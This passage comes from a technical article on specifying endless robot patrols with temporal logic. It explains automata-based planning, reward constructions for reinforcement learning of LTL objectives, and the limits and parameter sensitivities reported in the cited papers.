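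In this example, the right policy still has the highest discounted reward, 99.0. The continuity argument shows only that the ranking of policies is wrong. The theorem of Alur and colleagues shows that the optimal policy can be wrong too. The ranking matters if training stops early, because a learner that has reduced α to 0.0001 has already earned 99% of the available reward, yet its patrol is certain to end.

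Limit averages without memory have a different limitation, which is that they can't distinguish paths that differ only in their first few steps. Subramani and colleagues describe two such paths that lead to the same final state, where the agent stays for ever. The two paths have equal averages whatever the rewards. A discounted reward can rank one path above the other, and so can a formula such as F a, if a labels a place on only one of them. This doesn't matter for GF site alone, but it does if the robot also has to sign in at the gate before its first round.

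LTL has a limitation of its own. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces a single run, which either satisfies the formula or does not. An LTL formula can therefore sort such policies into two groups at most, and no formula can put three of them in strict order. The earlier third route for the patrol robot, on which it visits the site every tenth step, is a practical example:

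| | Slow route | Every tenth step | Fast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF site | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Limit average | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.995 | 49.4 | 19.5 | 39.1 |

Most owners would probably rank the policies in the order of the columns. The limit average gives that order, while GF site ties the two endless patrols. At this γ, the discounted reward ranks the best route first but puts the robot that breaks down ahead of the slower patrol. A stricter formula could exclude the patrol with ten-step gaps, but it would then score that patrol the same as the robot that breaks down. If the policies or the environment are random, satisfaction probabilities can fall between 0 and 1, so LTL can rank more than two policies.

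Some of the 17 formalisms can express all three, including an arbitrary function that assigns a number to each complete run. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms can be optimised efficiently in general. They leave the trade-off between expressive power and ease of training to later work.

### Learned rewards and policies without memory

These limits also apply to learned rewards. In reward learning, people judge an agent's attempts at a task, and a program fits a reward model to their judgements. Subramani and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that used this method to teach a simulated agent to do backflips. The usual reward model assigns a number to each transition, which assumes that a reward without memory can express the task. If the people judging a patrol robot care whether it has done a job since its last report, the model's output cannot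 depend on that unless the state includes it, however good the feedback is. Subramani and colleagues call for more work on learning other kinds of objective, and cite early attempts with reward machines, LTL and limit averages.

Subramani and colleagues compare formalisms only on stationary policies, whose choices depend on the current state alone, because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce them. This restriction matters for recurring tasks that need memory, such as the base-and-job mission. The negative results still hold when all policies are considered, because a formalism that cannot produce a certain ordering of the stationary policies also cannot produce an ordering of all policies that contains it. Some of the positive results do not carry over. The 17 formalisms also do not include reward machines with limit averages, which Le and colleagues use, so the limitations that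 Subramani and colleagues found for limit averages without memory do not apply to that combination.

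## Planning an endless patrol with automata

An engineer who knows the layout of a building and how a robot moves through it can plan a patrol directly from the LTL formula, without defining a reward. The formula concerns infinitely many steps, but the environment and the record of progress on the task each have finitely many states. Together they form a finite graph, which a computer can search for a patrol that never ends. A robot that doesn't know its environment's dynamics needs other methods.

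### An automaton for two sites

A Büchi automaton records progress. It has finitely many states and changes state as it reads the labels of a run one step at a time. Some of its states are accepting, and it accepts a run if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula, and programs such as LTL2BA build one automatically.

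For GF a ∧ GF b, three states are enough. The automaton starts in "need a", and only "round done" is accepting.

| Current state | After reading a | After reading b | After reading neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| need a | need b | need a | need a |
| need b | need b | round done | need b |
| round done | need b | need a | need a |

(If a and b are true at the same step, the next state is "round done" in every case.)

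Suppose a patrol begins with the labels –, a, –, b, b, –, a. The automaton's states after each step are: need a, need b, need b, round done, need a, need a, need b. The second b does not complete a round, because the robot has not returned to a since the first b. If the robot now stays at a forever, the automaton stays in "need b". It has passed through "round done" only once, so it rejects the run.

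The automaton returns to "round done" only after new visits to both sites, and it will always return there if the robot keeps visiting both. In each round, the automaton counts a visit to a before a visit to b, but the robot can visit them in any order because a visit out of turn doesn't count towards the current round. The same design works for n sites with n + 1 states.

### A lead-in and a cycle

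For example, suppose a corridor has three cells, with site a at the left end and site b at the right end. The robot starts in the middle, and at each step it either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. The product of the corridor and the automaton has one state for each pair of a cell and an automaton state. When the robot arrives in a cell, the automaton reads that cell's label, and the cell and the automaton's new state form the next product state. Only five of the nine pairs can occur.

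| Robot's cell | Automaton state | Best move | Steps to the next "round done" |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle | need a | left | 3 |
| a | need b | right | 2 |
| middle | need b | right | 1 |
| b | round done | left | 0 |
| b | need a | left | 4 |

A planner now has to find an accepting state that the robot can reach from the start and can then reach again from itself. The only candidate is the cell b with "round done". The robot gets there in three moves and returns to it in four, which gives the plan

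$$\text{left, right, right, then (left, left, right, right) repeated for ever.}$$

Seven moves describe the whole endless run. The repeated part contains "round done", so "round done" occurs infinitely often and the run satisfies the formula. In the middle cell, the robot goes left or right depending on the automaton state.

By the earlier pigeonhole argument, if a robot can do the task in a deterministic system, it can do it with a plan of this form. A failed search therefore proves that no run satisfies the formula. Smith and colleagues also proved that a lead-in and a cycle are enough to minimise the longest time between uploads.

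The search is fast, with a running time proportional to the number of states and transitions. *Optimal Receding Horizon Control for Finite Deterministic Systems with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Svoreňová, Černá and Belta, 2013) uses Tarjan's algorithm, which sorts the states into groups whose members can all reach one another. In the two-route patrol, no visit to the site on the fast route lies on a cycle, so the search rules that route out, however long the motor lasts. This method doesn't require choosing a horizon, but the model must include the motor's wear.

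For their data-gathering car, Smith and colleagues combined a road map of 26 states with an automaton of 16 states. The product had 416 states, 52 of them accepting, and finding the best plan took about 6 seconds on a standard laptop.

### When moves can fail

A fixed list of moves is unreliable if the robot can slip. Suppose each move in the corridor fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the robot where it was. If the first "left" of the cycle fails, the remaining moves take the robot only to the middle and back to b, so it misses site a. A policy that chooses the best move for the current product state avoids this problem because it accounts for the slip at the next step.

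In a random environment the product is itself an MDP. If the robot takes action u in environment state s while the automaton is in state q, then

$$\Pr\big[(s,q) \to (s',q')\big] = P(s' \mid s,u), \quad \text{where } q' \text{ follows } q \text{ after the label of } s'.$$

This requires the automaton to have exactly one next state for each label, as *Temporal Logic Motion Control using Actor-Critic Methods* (2012) points out. Büchi automata do not always meet this requirement. For example, one for FG site has to switch at some step to a mode that allows no more absences, and the labels so far do not determine when. The planner can choose when to switch along with the moves if the system is deterministic, but in a random system the right moment may depend on slips that have not happened yet.

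The usual remedy is a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has a list of pairs of sets of states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. For FG site, two states are enough, with "away" in the first set and "at the site" in the second. A Büchi automaton is the special case with a single pair whose first set is empty, as defined in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

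Cycles also need to be replaced, because the robot may slip off them. Their replacement is an end component, a set of product states with one or more allowed actions in each state. These actions never lead out of the set, and they make every state in it reachable from every other. An end component resembles the closed patrols in the average-reward construction of Le and colleagues, but it can allow several actions in each state. It is accepting if, for some Rabin pair, it contains a state from the second set and none from the first. In the corridor with slips, the five product states and all their actions form an accepting end component.

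### From satisfaction to reaching a set of states

Once the robot is in an accepting end component, it can satisfy the formula with probability 1. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) describes a simple way to do this, which is to pick among the allowed actions at random. From any state in the component, there is then some probability, at least ε, of reaching a required state within n steps, where n is the number of states. The probability of failing in k such attempts in a row is at most

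$$(1-\varepsilon)^k,$$

which goes to 0 as k grows. After each success the same argument applies again, so the visits never stop.

Conversely, almost every run that satisfies the formula ends up in an accepting end component. If a run takes an action in some state infinitely often, and that action has a positive probability of leading to another state, then with probability 1 the run also visits that other state infinitely often. The set of states and actions that the run uses infinitely often is therefore closed, and it is connected because the run keeps returning to all of its states. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* relies on the same fact.

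Together, these two arguments show that the highest satisfaction probability equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component, a result that *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2011) takes from the theory of model checking. Reaching a set of states is a standard planning problem. Let x(v) be the highest probability of getting there from product state v. It is 1 inside the accepting end components and 0 where the robot can no longer reach one. Everywhere else,

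$$x(v) = \max_u \sum_{v'} P(v' \mid v, u)\, x(v'),$$

and if these equations have several solutions, the smallest is the right one.

Suppose, for example, that the robot starts in a lobby outside the corridor. A ramp takes it into the corridor with probability 0.9, but otherwise it falls and breaks. A lift takes it there with probability 0.5, returns it to the lobby with probability 0.49 and breaks it with probability 0.01. A robot that keeps trying the lift succeeds with probability

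$$x = 0.5 + 0.49x, \quad \text{so } x = \frac{0.5}{0.51} \approx 0.98.$$

The lift is the better choice, although the ramp is more likely to work on the first attempt. This calculation takes only one fact from the endless patrol, that the robot can patrol the corridor forever.

To find the accepting end components, Guo and Zavlanos's algorithm takes each Rabin pair in turn and removes the states that the robot may visit only finitely often. It then splits the remaining states into connected groups, removes actions that might lead out of a group, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Any remaining group that contains a required state is accepting.

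### When the probability is zero

Some reasonable patrols have no accepting end component. In an example from Guo and Zavlanos, a robot moves back and forth between a base and a second cell, which contains an obstacle with probability 0.01. The task is GF base ∧ G ¬obstacle. The robot is certain to collide eventually, so the probability of satisfying the task is 0.

According to Guo and Zavlanos, most existing planners returned no solution in such cases. They instead drop the requirement that the set be closed and plan within a connected group of states, with a large penalty for leaving it. They tested this on a patrol of three base stations, one of which was surrounded by cells with a 1% chance of an obstacle. In 1,000 simulations with a penalty of 300, the robot reached the group 894 times and then completed an accepting stretch of the patrol 852 times. With a penalty of 270, it completed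 one 4 times, so an engineer using this method would have to tune the penalty carefully.

### Two policies for the same patrol

Within an accepting end component, planners have often used a round-robin policy, which cycles through the allowed actions in each state. Like random choice, this guarantees that the robot visits every state of the component infinitely often. It also makes the robot turn round, reverse and wait merely because those actions are allowed.

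Guo and Zavlanos measured how wasteful this is on the task of visiting three base stations forever while avoiding obstacles. Their simulated robot moved among 25 cells and could face four directions, which gave 100 states. Driving forward worked with probability 0.8 and otherwise took the robot to one side, and turns could fall short or go too far. The automaton had 8 states and the product had 700, with one accepting end component.

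They compared round-robin with a policy that minimises the average cost within the component. To find this policy, they solved a linear program whose variables are the long-run frequencies of each state and action. Building the product took 5.8 seconds and computing the policy 0.2 seconds. In 1,000 simulations, the cost between visits to accepting states was about 50 under the optimised policy and about 400 under round-robin. The optimised policy also visited each station far more often. When the robot had to collect a supply between stations, the costs were about 70 and 550.

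PRISM, a separate program for checking probabilistic models, confirmed that the robot could do the task with probability 1. Both policies achieve this, so they satisfy the formula equally well despite the eightfold difference in cost. Round-robin is an easy baseline to beat, since it is designed only to guarantee that the visits continue. The comparison is best read as a warning against deploying a policy just because it satisfies the formula.

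A long-run average ignores the lead-in, so optimising it can also produce a plan with a needlessly high lead-in cost. In the supply task, a plan that optimised only the endless part had a lead-in cost of 180.7. When Guo and Zavlanos gave the lead-in a small weight, its cost fell to 62.4, while the cost of the endless part rose only from 66.1 to 67.1.

### How the automata grow

In the worst case, the size of a Büchi automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula. The formula G(alarm → XXX report), for example, requires a report exactly three steps after every alarm. The automaton has to record which of the last three steps had an alarm, and there are 2³ = 8 possibilities. With ten X's there are 1,024. For deterministic Rabin automata the known bound is worse still. Guo and Zavlanos give it as

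$$2^{2^{O(n \log n)}}$$

for a formula of length n.

Real missions tend to stay far below these limits. Plain patrols need only one more state than the number of sites, and Smith and colleagues do not consider the exponential growth a problem in practice because formulas are usually short. Still, one extra clause can slow planning considerably. When they also barred their car from uploading at one of the two lots after it gathered data at a particular place, the automaton grew from 16 states to 29 and the planning time rose from 6 seconds to 22.

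The environment multiplies whatever size the automaton has. Guo and Zavlanos repeated the supply task on larger and larger maps:

| | 25 cells | 841 cells |
|---|---|---|
| States in the product | 4,224 | about 100,000 |
| Time to find the accepting end components | 4 seconds | about 2.6 hours |
| Time to compute the policy | 0.2 seconds | 32 seconds |

Most of the planning time goes into finding where an endless patrol is possible, and comparatively little into choosing the best one. The engineer does this planning once, before the robot starts, as long as the map and the task don't change.

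### Planning a few steps at a time

Robots often have to respond to unexpected events, such as a new obstacle or a chance to collect something useful. With a receding-horizon planner, the robot plans a short path based on what it can currently observe, takes the first step and then plans again. A finite-horizon score alone could lead the robot to abandon its patrol. The automaton prevents this by supplying a measure of progress.

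Ding, Lazar and Belta (2012), in *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems*, call this measure an energy function. The energy of a product state is the length of the shortest path from it to an accepting state from which the robot can keep reaching accepting states forever. If no such path exists, the energy is infinite. The last column of the table gives the energies for the corridor, which range from 0 to 4.

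Cai and colleagues use a similar function and let the robot collect as much reward as it can within three rules:

1. If the previous plan did not reach an accepting state, the new plan must end at a lower energy than the previous one did.
2. If the previous plan reached an accepting state at its i-th step, the new plan must reach one at step i − 1.
3. If the robot has just been at an accepting state, the new plan may end anywhere with finite energy.

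The energy can take only finitely many values, so the first rule cannot apply forever, and eventually a plan reaches an accepting state. The second rule then stops the robot from delaying its arrival. After that, the third rule applies and the process repeats, so the robot visits accepting states infinitely often. A plan that obeys the rules always exists, because the robot can keep the rest of its old plan and add one suitable step at the end.

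Suppose the corridor robot plans only one step ahead and earns a reward for every step it spends at b. Without the rules, it would go to b and stay there. The rules allow it one extra step at b after it completes a round, which raises its energy from 0 to 4. Its energy must then fall at every step, so the robot has to go to the middle, on to a, and back through the middle to b. Planning one step ahead is therefore enough for it to patrol for ever while still collecting rewards at b.

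Cai and colleagues used a horizon of N = 4 in a simulated environment of 100 cells, where the rewards changed at every step and the robot could see only those nearby. The automaton for their four-station mission had 28 states, so its product with the environment had 2,800. Preparing the product and the energy function took 4.7 seconds, and each step of the patrol then took 1 to 3 seconds. In the worst case, the time per step grows exponentially with N. On a map of 900 cells, doubling the horizon from 4 to 8 increased the average time per step from 3.1 to 4.8 seconds.

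Svoreňová and colleagues plan for a robot that carries packages back and forth between two stocks, returns to its base infinitely often and avoids dangerous cells. Each cell has a changing penalty, which the robot can observe only from nearby. The planning horizon is h = 9 time units, enough for at most four moves, since a straight move takes 2 units and a diagonal one 3. The planner predicts observed penalties only within this horizon and uses long-run average penalties after that, but the paths it considers can be longer than nine units.

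This planner alternates between two phases. In the first, it considers only paths on which every move brings the robot closer to an accepting state, and takes the first step of the path with the lowest expected penalty. In the second, it follows a delivery route with a low average penalty for a limited number of deliveries before returning to the first phase. The first phase guarantees that the robot keeps returning to accepting states, and the second keeps the average penalty low. Over 20 rounds of simulation, the average penalty per delivery stayed well below 5.4, the lowest expected average for any plan that does not observe penalties along the way.

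All these guarantees depend on the task remaining possible. Halfway through the 200-step simulation by Cai and colleagues, the places the robot was supposed to survey disappeared. Their planner treats the patrol as a soft constraint, so the product also contains penalized transitions that break the patrol's rules. The robot kept patrolling the remaining stations and reaching accepting states of this relaxed product. If the survey points never came back, however, its run would violate the original formula.

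## Turning a recurring task into a reward that can be learned

To plan a patrol with an automaton, an engineer must know which transitions are possible and, if moves can fail, how probable each transition is. Without that knowledge, the robot has to learn by trial and error. The engineer can still run the automaton alongside the robot, because the automaton comes from the formula and reads only labels. After each move, the training program updates the automaton's state and gives the learner the new product state, so the engineer doesn't have to build the product in advance.

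Q-learning is a standard algorithm for this setting. It keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the robot moves to s′ and receives reward r, the algorithm shifts Q(s, a) part of the way towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Q-learning is model-free, which means that it never estimates the transition probabilities.

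The engineer still has to choose the reward r. A reward of 1 per visit measures how often the site is visited, so it can favour a fast but risky route over a slower, reliable one. For GF site, which requires visiting the site infinitely often, a better reward would give the same score to every patrol that keeps returning, however slowly, and a lower score to every patrol that eventually stops.

### A small chance of finishing at each visit

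Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, achieve this by turning the endless task into one that ends. Their construction has three steps:

1. Translate the formula into a suitable Büchi automaton. For a patrol, an automaton like the one with the states "need a", "need b" and "round done" will do.
2. Run the automaton with the environment, and note each accepting transition. For GF site this is a visit, and for several sites it is a completed round.
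3. Add an end state and choose a number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1. At each accepting transition, the run moves to the end state with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as usual. Reaching the end state earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns anything.

The training program itself makes the random draw, so this step requires no knowledge of the environment. The end state exists only during training, so the finished policy patrols without it.

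A policy's score is its probability of reaching the end state. A run avoids the end state at n accepting transitions in a row with probability ζⁿ, so a run with n of them scores 1 − ζⁿ. With ζ = 0.99, the scores are:

| Visits in the whole run | Probability of reaching the end state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.395 |
| 100 | 0.634 |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 |
| infinitely many | 1 |

In the two-route patrol, the fast route therefore scores 0.395 and the slow route scores 1. The time between visits makes no difference, so a robot that visits every tenth step also scores 1. A longer-lasting motor would not change which route scores higher, because the fast route scores below 1 for any finite number of visits.

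For every ζ, a policy reaches the end state with probability 1 exactly when it satisfies the formula with probability 1. So if any policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, the optimal policies are the ones that do, for any ζ.

The choice of ζ matters when no policy is certain to succeed. Suppose the slow route has a 10% chance of a breakdown before the first visit. Its score and its satisfaction probability are both 0.9. The fast route still has satisfaction probability 0, but its score is 1 − ζ⁵⁰, which is 0.395 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.995 for ζ = 0.9. With ζ = 0.9, the optimal policy therefore takes the fast route. It takes the slow route only if ζ is above about 0.955. If the fast route lasted for a million visits, ζ would have to be above about 0.9999977.

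In general, the score p of a policy that makes a fixed choice in each product state is never below its satisfaction probability q, and it exceeds q by a limited amount:

$$q \leq p \leq q + (1-\zeta) f$$

Here f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into a group of states it never leaves, and δ is the gap between the best and next-best satisfaction probabilities. Hahn and colleagues show that the reward selects an optimal policy whenever (1 − ζ)f is below δ for every such policy. A ζ close enough to 1 therefore always exists, but f and δ depend on transition probabilities that the engineer doesn't know.

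They tested the method on 21 small models with between 3 and 122 states, and a model checker with full access to each model confirmed the learned probabilities. One model, called "deferred", resembles the two-route patrol. One choice leads through a long chain of accepting transitions to a dead end, while the other leads to accepting transitions that start later but recur for ever. Every ζ favours the second choice in theory, but with low values of ζ, Q-learning rated both choices as equally good after 20,000 episodes and picked between them at random, which gave a satisfaction probability of 0.5. It chose correctly with ζ closer to 1. Low values of ζ can make the two scores almost equal. In the two-route patrol, for example, the fast route's score is only about 10⁻¹⁵ below 1 when ζ = 0.5.

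### Paying at every visit

A ζ close to 1 delays the reward. A robot on an endless patrol reaches the end state after 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions on average. With ζ = 0.9999, that is 10,000 accepting transitions, or about 40,000 steps on the slow route, and the learner receives no reward until then.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, solve this by paying a reward of 1 at every accepting transition while keeping the random end. The expected total is then

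$$\frac{\text{probability of reaching the end state}}{1-\zeta}.$$

With ζ = 0.99, the slow route earns 100 and the fast route 39.5. Every policy's score grows by the same factor, so the ranking of policies and the guarantees stay the same. The guarantees still depend on an unknown threshold.

Instead of ending runs at random, the training program can give a reward of 1 for the first accepting transition, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third and so on. The expected totals are the same, because ζⁱ is the probability that, under random ending, a run would still be going after i accepting transitions. Hahn and colleagues sum up the rule as "discount whenever you have earned a reward". Ordinary discounting reduces the value of a visit for every step the robot takes to get there, which penalises slow patrols, whereas this rule reduces it only for each earlier visit.

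### Two discount factors

A closely related scheme came out a few months earlier. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use two discount factors, γ_B and γ, with γ much closer to 1:

| | Reward | Factor applied to all later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting state | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| Any other state | 0 | γ |

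If γ were 1, a run with n accepting visits would earn 1 − γ_Bⁿ, the same as in the reachability construction with γ_B in place of ζ. Keeping γ slightly below 1 means the standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies.

With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the slow route scores about 0.997 and the fast route about 0.395. If both factors were 0.99, the scheme would be ordinary discounting, which favours the fast route at that value. The gap between the two factors is therefore essential. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that every policy's score approaches its satisfaction probability as γ goes to 1, provided that

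$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B} \to 0.$$

An engineer can ensure this by, for example, setting 1 − γ_B to the square root of 1 − γ.

They also prove that every γ above some threshold makes the optimal policy correct. The threshold again depends on the environment, and here it matters even when a policy is certain to succeed. The earlier example had a reliable route with a visit every 1,000 steps and a risky route with a 10% chance of an immediate breakdown. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the reliable route scores only about 0.5, less than the risky route, because the small discount at each step adds up over the 1,000 steps between visits. Raising γ to 0.999999 increases the reliable route's score to about 0.91, just above the risky route's. The reachability construction gives the reliable route a score of 1 for any ζ, as long as the learner does not discount by time.

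Bozkurt and colleagues tested their method on a simulated nursery robot that must repeatedly check on a baby and return to its charger while avoiding a danger zone. When the robot tries to leave the baby, it has a 10% chance of hitting the wall and waking the baby, in which case it must notify an adult. If the baby is still asleep, the robot must return to the charger without disturbing the adult. The automaton had 47 states and the product had 940. After 100,000 episodes, the learned policy moved the robot between the baby and the charger while the baby slept, and took it by the shortest path to the adult when the baby was awake.

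Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, objects that such methods need too much experience and that it is unclear how to choose their key parameters. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, address the rarity of the rewards. They replace the usual true-or-false labels with graded ones, so that small changes in the robot's actions produce small changes in its reward. A simulator computes these changes, so the learner can tell which way to adjust even before the robot has reached a site. Their learners achieved up to twice the return of learners trained with true-or-false labels.

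### What goes wrong without discounting

Several later papers kept the two-discount reward but set γ to exactly 1. This seems to remove the bias against slow patrols, but it causes another problem. Learning algorithms such as Q-learning search for values that satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the reward there plus the discounted average value of the next state. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* that with γ = 1, this equation can have wrong solutions as well as the right one.

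Their example has three states. From the start, the robot can go to an accepting state or to a useless one, and it then stays there forever. The equations for the two final states are

$$V(\text{accepting}) = 1 - \gamma_B + \gamma_B V(\text{accepting}), \qquad V(\text{useless}) = V(\text{useless}).$$

The first equation gives a value of 1. The second is true for any number, so the useless state could have a value of 2, and the robot would then go there. Xuan and colleagues prove that only the right solution gives every closed group of states without an accepting state a value of 0.

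Starting the table at 0 fixes this example but not others. Suppose a robot can either wait or attempt a jump that succeeds half the time, with a value of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the first jump succeeds, the learner may set the value of jumping to 1. If the robot then waits, the value of waiting also becomes 1, because the robot can still jump afterwards. Later jumps bring the value of jumping down to 0.5, but nothing brings down the value of waiting, because waiting returns the robot to the same state, where the best action still seems to be worth 1. The robot therefore waits forever. With any discount below 1, the value of waiting would shrink each time the robot waited.

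Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove that Q-learning without a discount finds the highest probability of reaching a goal if waiting of this kind is impossible. They assume that there is no end component outside the final states, so the agent cannot put off the end of the run indefinitely. The algorithm needs no parameter that depends on the transition probabilities. In the proof, the expected time until the run ends takes the usual role of the discount factor. The algorithm stores one value and one visit count per state and action, whereas a learner that estimates the transition probabilities may need a number for each state, action and next state. For 1,000 states and four actions, this is 8,000 numbers instead of up to 4 million. On a standard set of benchmarks, a version that replays each episode backwards found the optimal value every time,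 with far less experience than the best earlier method.

The reachability construction turns a patrol into this kind of problem, but most patrol robots violate the assumption because they can stand still. The usual remedy is to merge each end component into a single state, but to find the end components, an engineer has to know which transitions are possible, or the robot has to discover them first. This version of Q-learning has no parameter to tune, though the threshold for ζ still applies.

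### An automaton that guesses once

All these schemes need a Büchi automaton whose next state the learner can determine during the run. A deterministic automaton is enough for patrols such as GF a ∧ GF b, but FG site needs a nondeterministic one, which has to guess when the robot has settled at the site for good.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton keeps such guesses to a minimum. It has two parts, and after it jumps from the first to the second, it never makes another choice. For FG site, the automaton starts in a non-accepting state. At any step, the agent can use an extra action to declare that it has settled. From then on, each step at the site is accepting, but a single step away from it leads to a dead state. If wind can blow the robot off the site until a door closes behind it, the robot can delay its declaration until the door is shut. It needs to know only the current state to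 do this.

Unrestricted guessing can require knowledge of the future. For example, an automaton for the formula "X heads ∨ X ¬heads" might have to guess the result of a coin toss beforehand and accept only if the guess is right. Every run satisfies the formula, but no policy can make this automaton accept with a probability above one half, so any reward based on the automaton would undervalue the policy. Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if, in every MDP, the highest probability of acceptance equals the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Standard translations from LTL to limit-deterministic automata produce automata with this property, so the rewards described above can be used for every LTL task.

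### Why rewards fail on Rabin automata

In a deterministic Rabin automaton, each state and input lead to only one next state, and every LTL formula can be translated into such an automaton. This made these automata the obvious first choice for learning, and Sadigh and colleagues used them in 2014. For each Rabin pair, the learner received a positive reward for states that should recur and a negative reward for states that should not.

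Hahn and colleagues found a counterexample with four rooms in a square. The robot starts in one corner, its two neighbouring rooms are safe, and the opposite corner is forbidden. At each step, the robot can rest or move to one of the two adjacent rooms, here with equal probability. The task is to settle in either safe room without ever entering the forbidden one. A robot that moves once and then rests succeeds with probability 1. But the Rabin automaton has one pair for each safe room, and the reward for a pair pays only for its own room. If the robot lands in the other room, it does better by moving on, at the risk of entering the forbidden room. Its probability x of success satisfies

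$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,x, \quad \text{so } x = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* that no reward can work if it depends only on the Rabin automaton's states and transitions. The argument is easiest to see with a robot in a corridor between sites a and b that returns to the middle after each visit. Its task is the opposite of a patrol, FG ¬a ∨ FG ¬b, which requires it to eventually stop visiting at least one of the sites. A three-state Rabin automaton that remembers only the latest label can express this task.

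1. A robot that always goes left gives up b, and one that always goes right gives up a. Both policies satisfy the task with probability 1, so a correct reward would have to make both optimal.
2. For discounted rewards, average rewards and the other usual objectives, if two such policies are optimal, then a policy that chooses between their actions at random at every step is optimal too.
3. The random policy keeps visiting both sites with probability 1, so it violates the task. The reward therefore cannot be correct.

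The proof allows the reward to have parameters tuned to the environment, so better tuning would not help.

The opposite task, the patrol GF a ∧ GF b, gives another explanation. If a correct reward existed, reversing its sign would produce a correct reward for the patrol. The usual objectives always have an optimal policy that makes a fixed choice in each product state. With this automaton, the robot is always in the same product state in the middle of the corridor, so a fixed choice would take it to only one of the sites.

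Patrols face the same difficulty, because an automaton that lists the sites to visit infinitely often, but does not record which ones the robot has visited in the current round, cannot support a correct reward of this kind. Adding memory, as the states "need a" and "need b" do, solves the problem. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, add a record of recent visits to an automaton with several accepting sets and reward the agent for entering a set it has not visited for a while. A patrol robot is then rewarded at each new site rather than only at the end of a round. They prove that the method finds an optimal policy when the discount factor is close enough to 1.

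### Learning in one unbroken run

The schemes with an end state or two discounts normally train in episodes, resetting the robot to its starting point after each one. The reset lets the robot recover from a wrong guess, such as declaring too early that it has settled. In a factory or on a remote site, it may be impossible to reset the robot, which then has to learn during a single run.

In 2022, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a translation to average rewards for this setting. Kazemi and colleagues later extended it in a journal paper. The translation rests on two assumptions:

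- The environment is communicating, which means that the robot can get from any state to any other. This excludes permanent breakdowns, so the method does not cover the two-route patrol.
- The task is an absolute liveness property, which means that adding any finite prefix to a satisfying run produces another satisfying run. GF site, FG site and F site qualify. G ¬obstacle does not, and neither does the base-and-job mission, because an early mistake can violate its ordering rule.

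Under these assumptions, the highest achievable probability of satisfying the specification is either 0 or 1. If the robot can do the task at all, it can recover from any bad start and do it with probability 1. Maximizing average reward then no longer involves a trade-off between a reliable route and a risky one, which caused the earlier failures.

The automaton can still make a mistake permanent, even though the robot itself can go anywhere. For FG a ∨ FG ¬a, the agent has to declare which of the two it will do, and it could not take back a wrong declaration. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that returns the automaton, but not the robot, to its initial state. The reward is 1 for an accepting transition, a negative constant c for a reset and 0 otherwise. Finitely many resets are harmless because they don't change the long-run average reward and the task tolerates any prefix.

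A run with infinitely many resets fails the task, so the penalty for resetting must be large enough to rule such runs out. Suppose the task is FG a ∨ GF b, the robot can stay at a for only 1,000 steps at a time, and it can visit b once every 100 steps. The correct policy patrols b and earns 0.01 per step. With c = −1, a robot could earn almost 1 per step without ever visiting b, by declaring that it has settled at a, leaving when it must, resetting the automaton and starting again. With c = −1,000, it would earn less this way than by patrolling b. In general, a penalty larger than 1/p is enough, where p is a lower bound on how often a policy resets if it never stops resetting. The penalty is therefore another parameter that depends on the unknown environment.

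With a suitable penalty, Differential Q-learning converges to an optimal policy. The algorithm works like ordinary Q-learning, but instead of discounting rewards, it subtracts a running estimate of the average reward at each step. For tasks such as GF site, where removing a prefix makes no difference either, the journal paper relaxes the first assumption to allow some states that the robot leaves for good under any policy.

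Kazemi and colleagues compared their average-reward method with the reachability construction and the two-discount scheme. They trained each method on each example with 200 random combinations of settings, for 10 million steps each, without resetting the environment. On many examples, the two older methods produced no successful policy with any combination. On every example, some combinations for the average-reward method reached probability 1, though others failed.

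They then let the two older methods use episodes, while the new method still trained in one unbroken run, and tuned all three by hand on ten examples. The new method was faster than both older methods on three examples and slower than both on another three. On one small grid it took 1 second, while the others took about 20 and 10, but on the "doublegrid" example it took 16 seconds, while the others took about 3 each. Its main advantage is therefore working without resets rather than learning faster.

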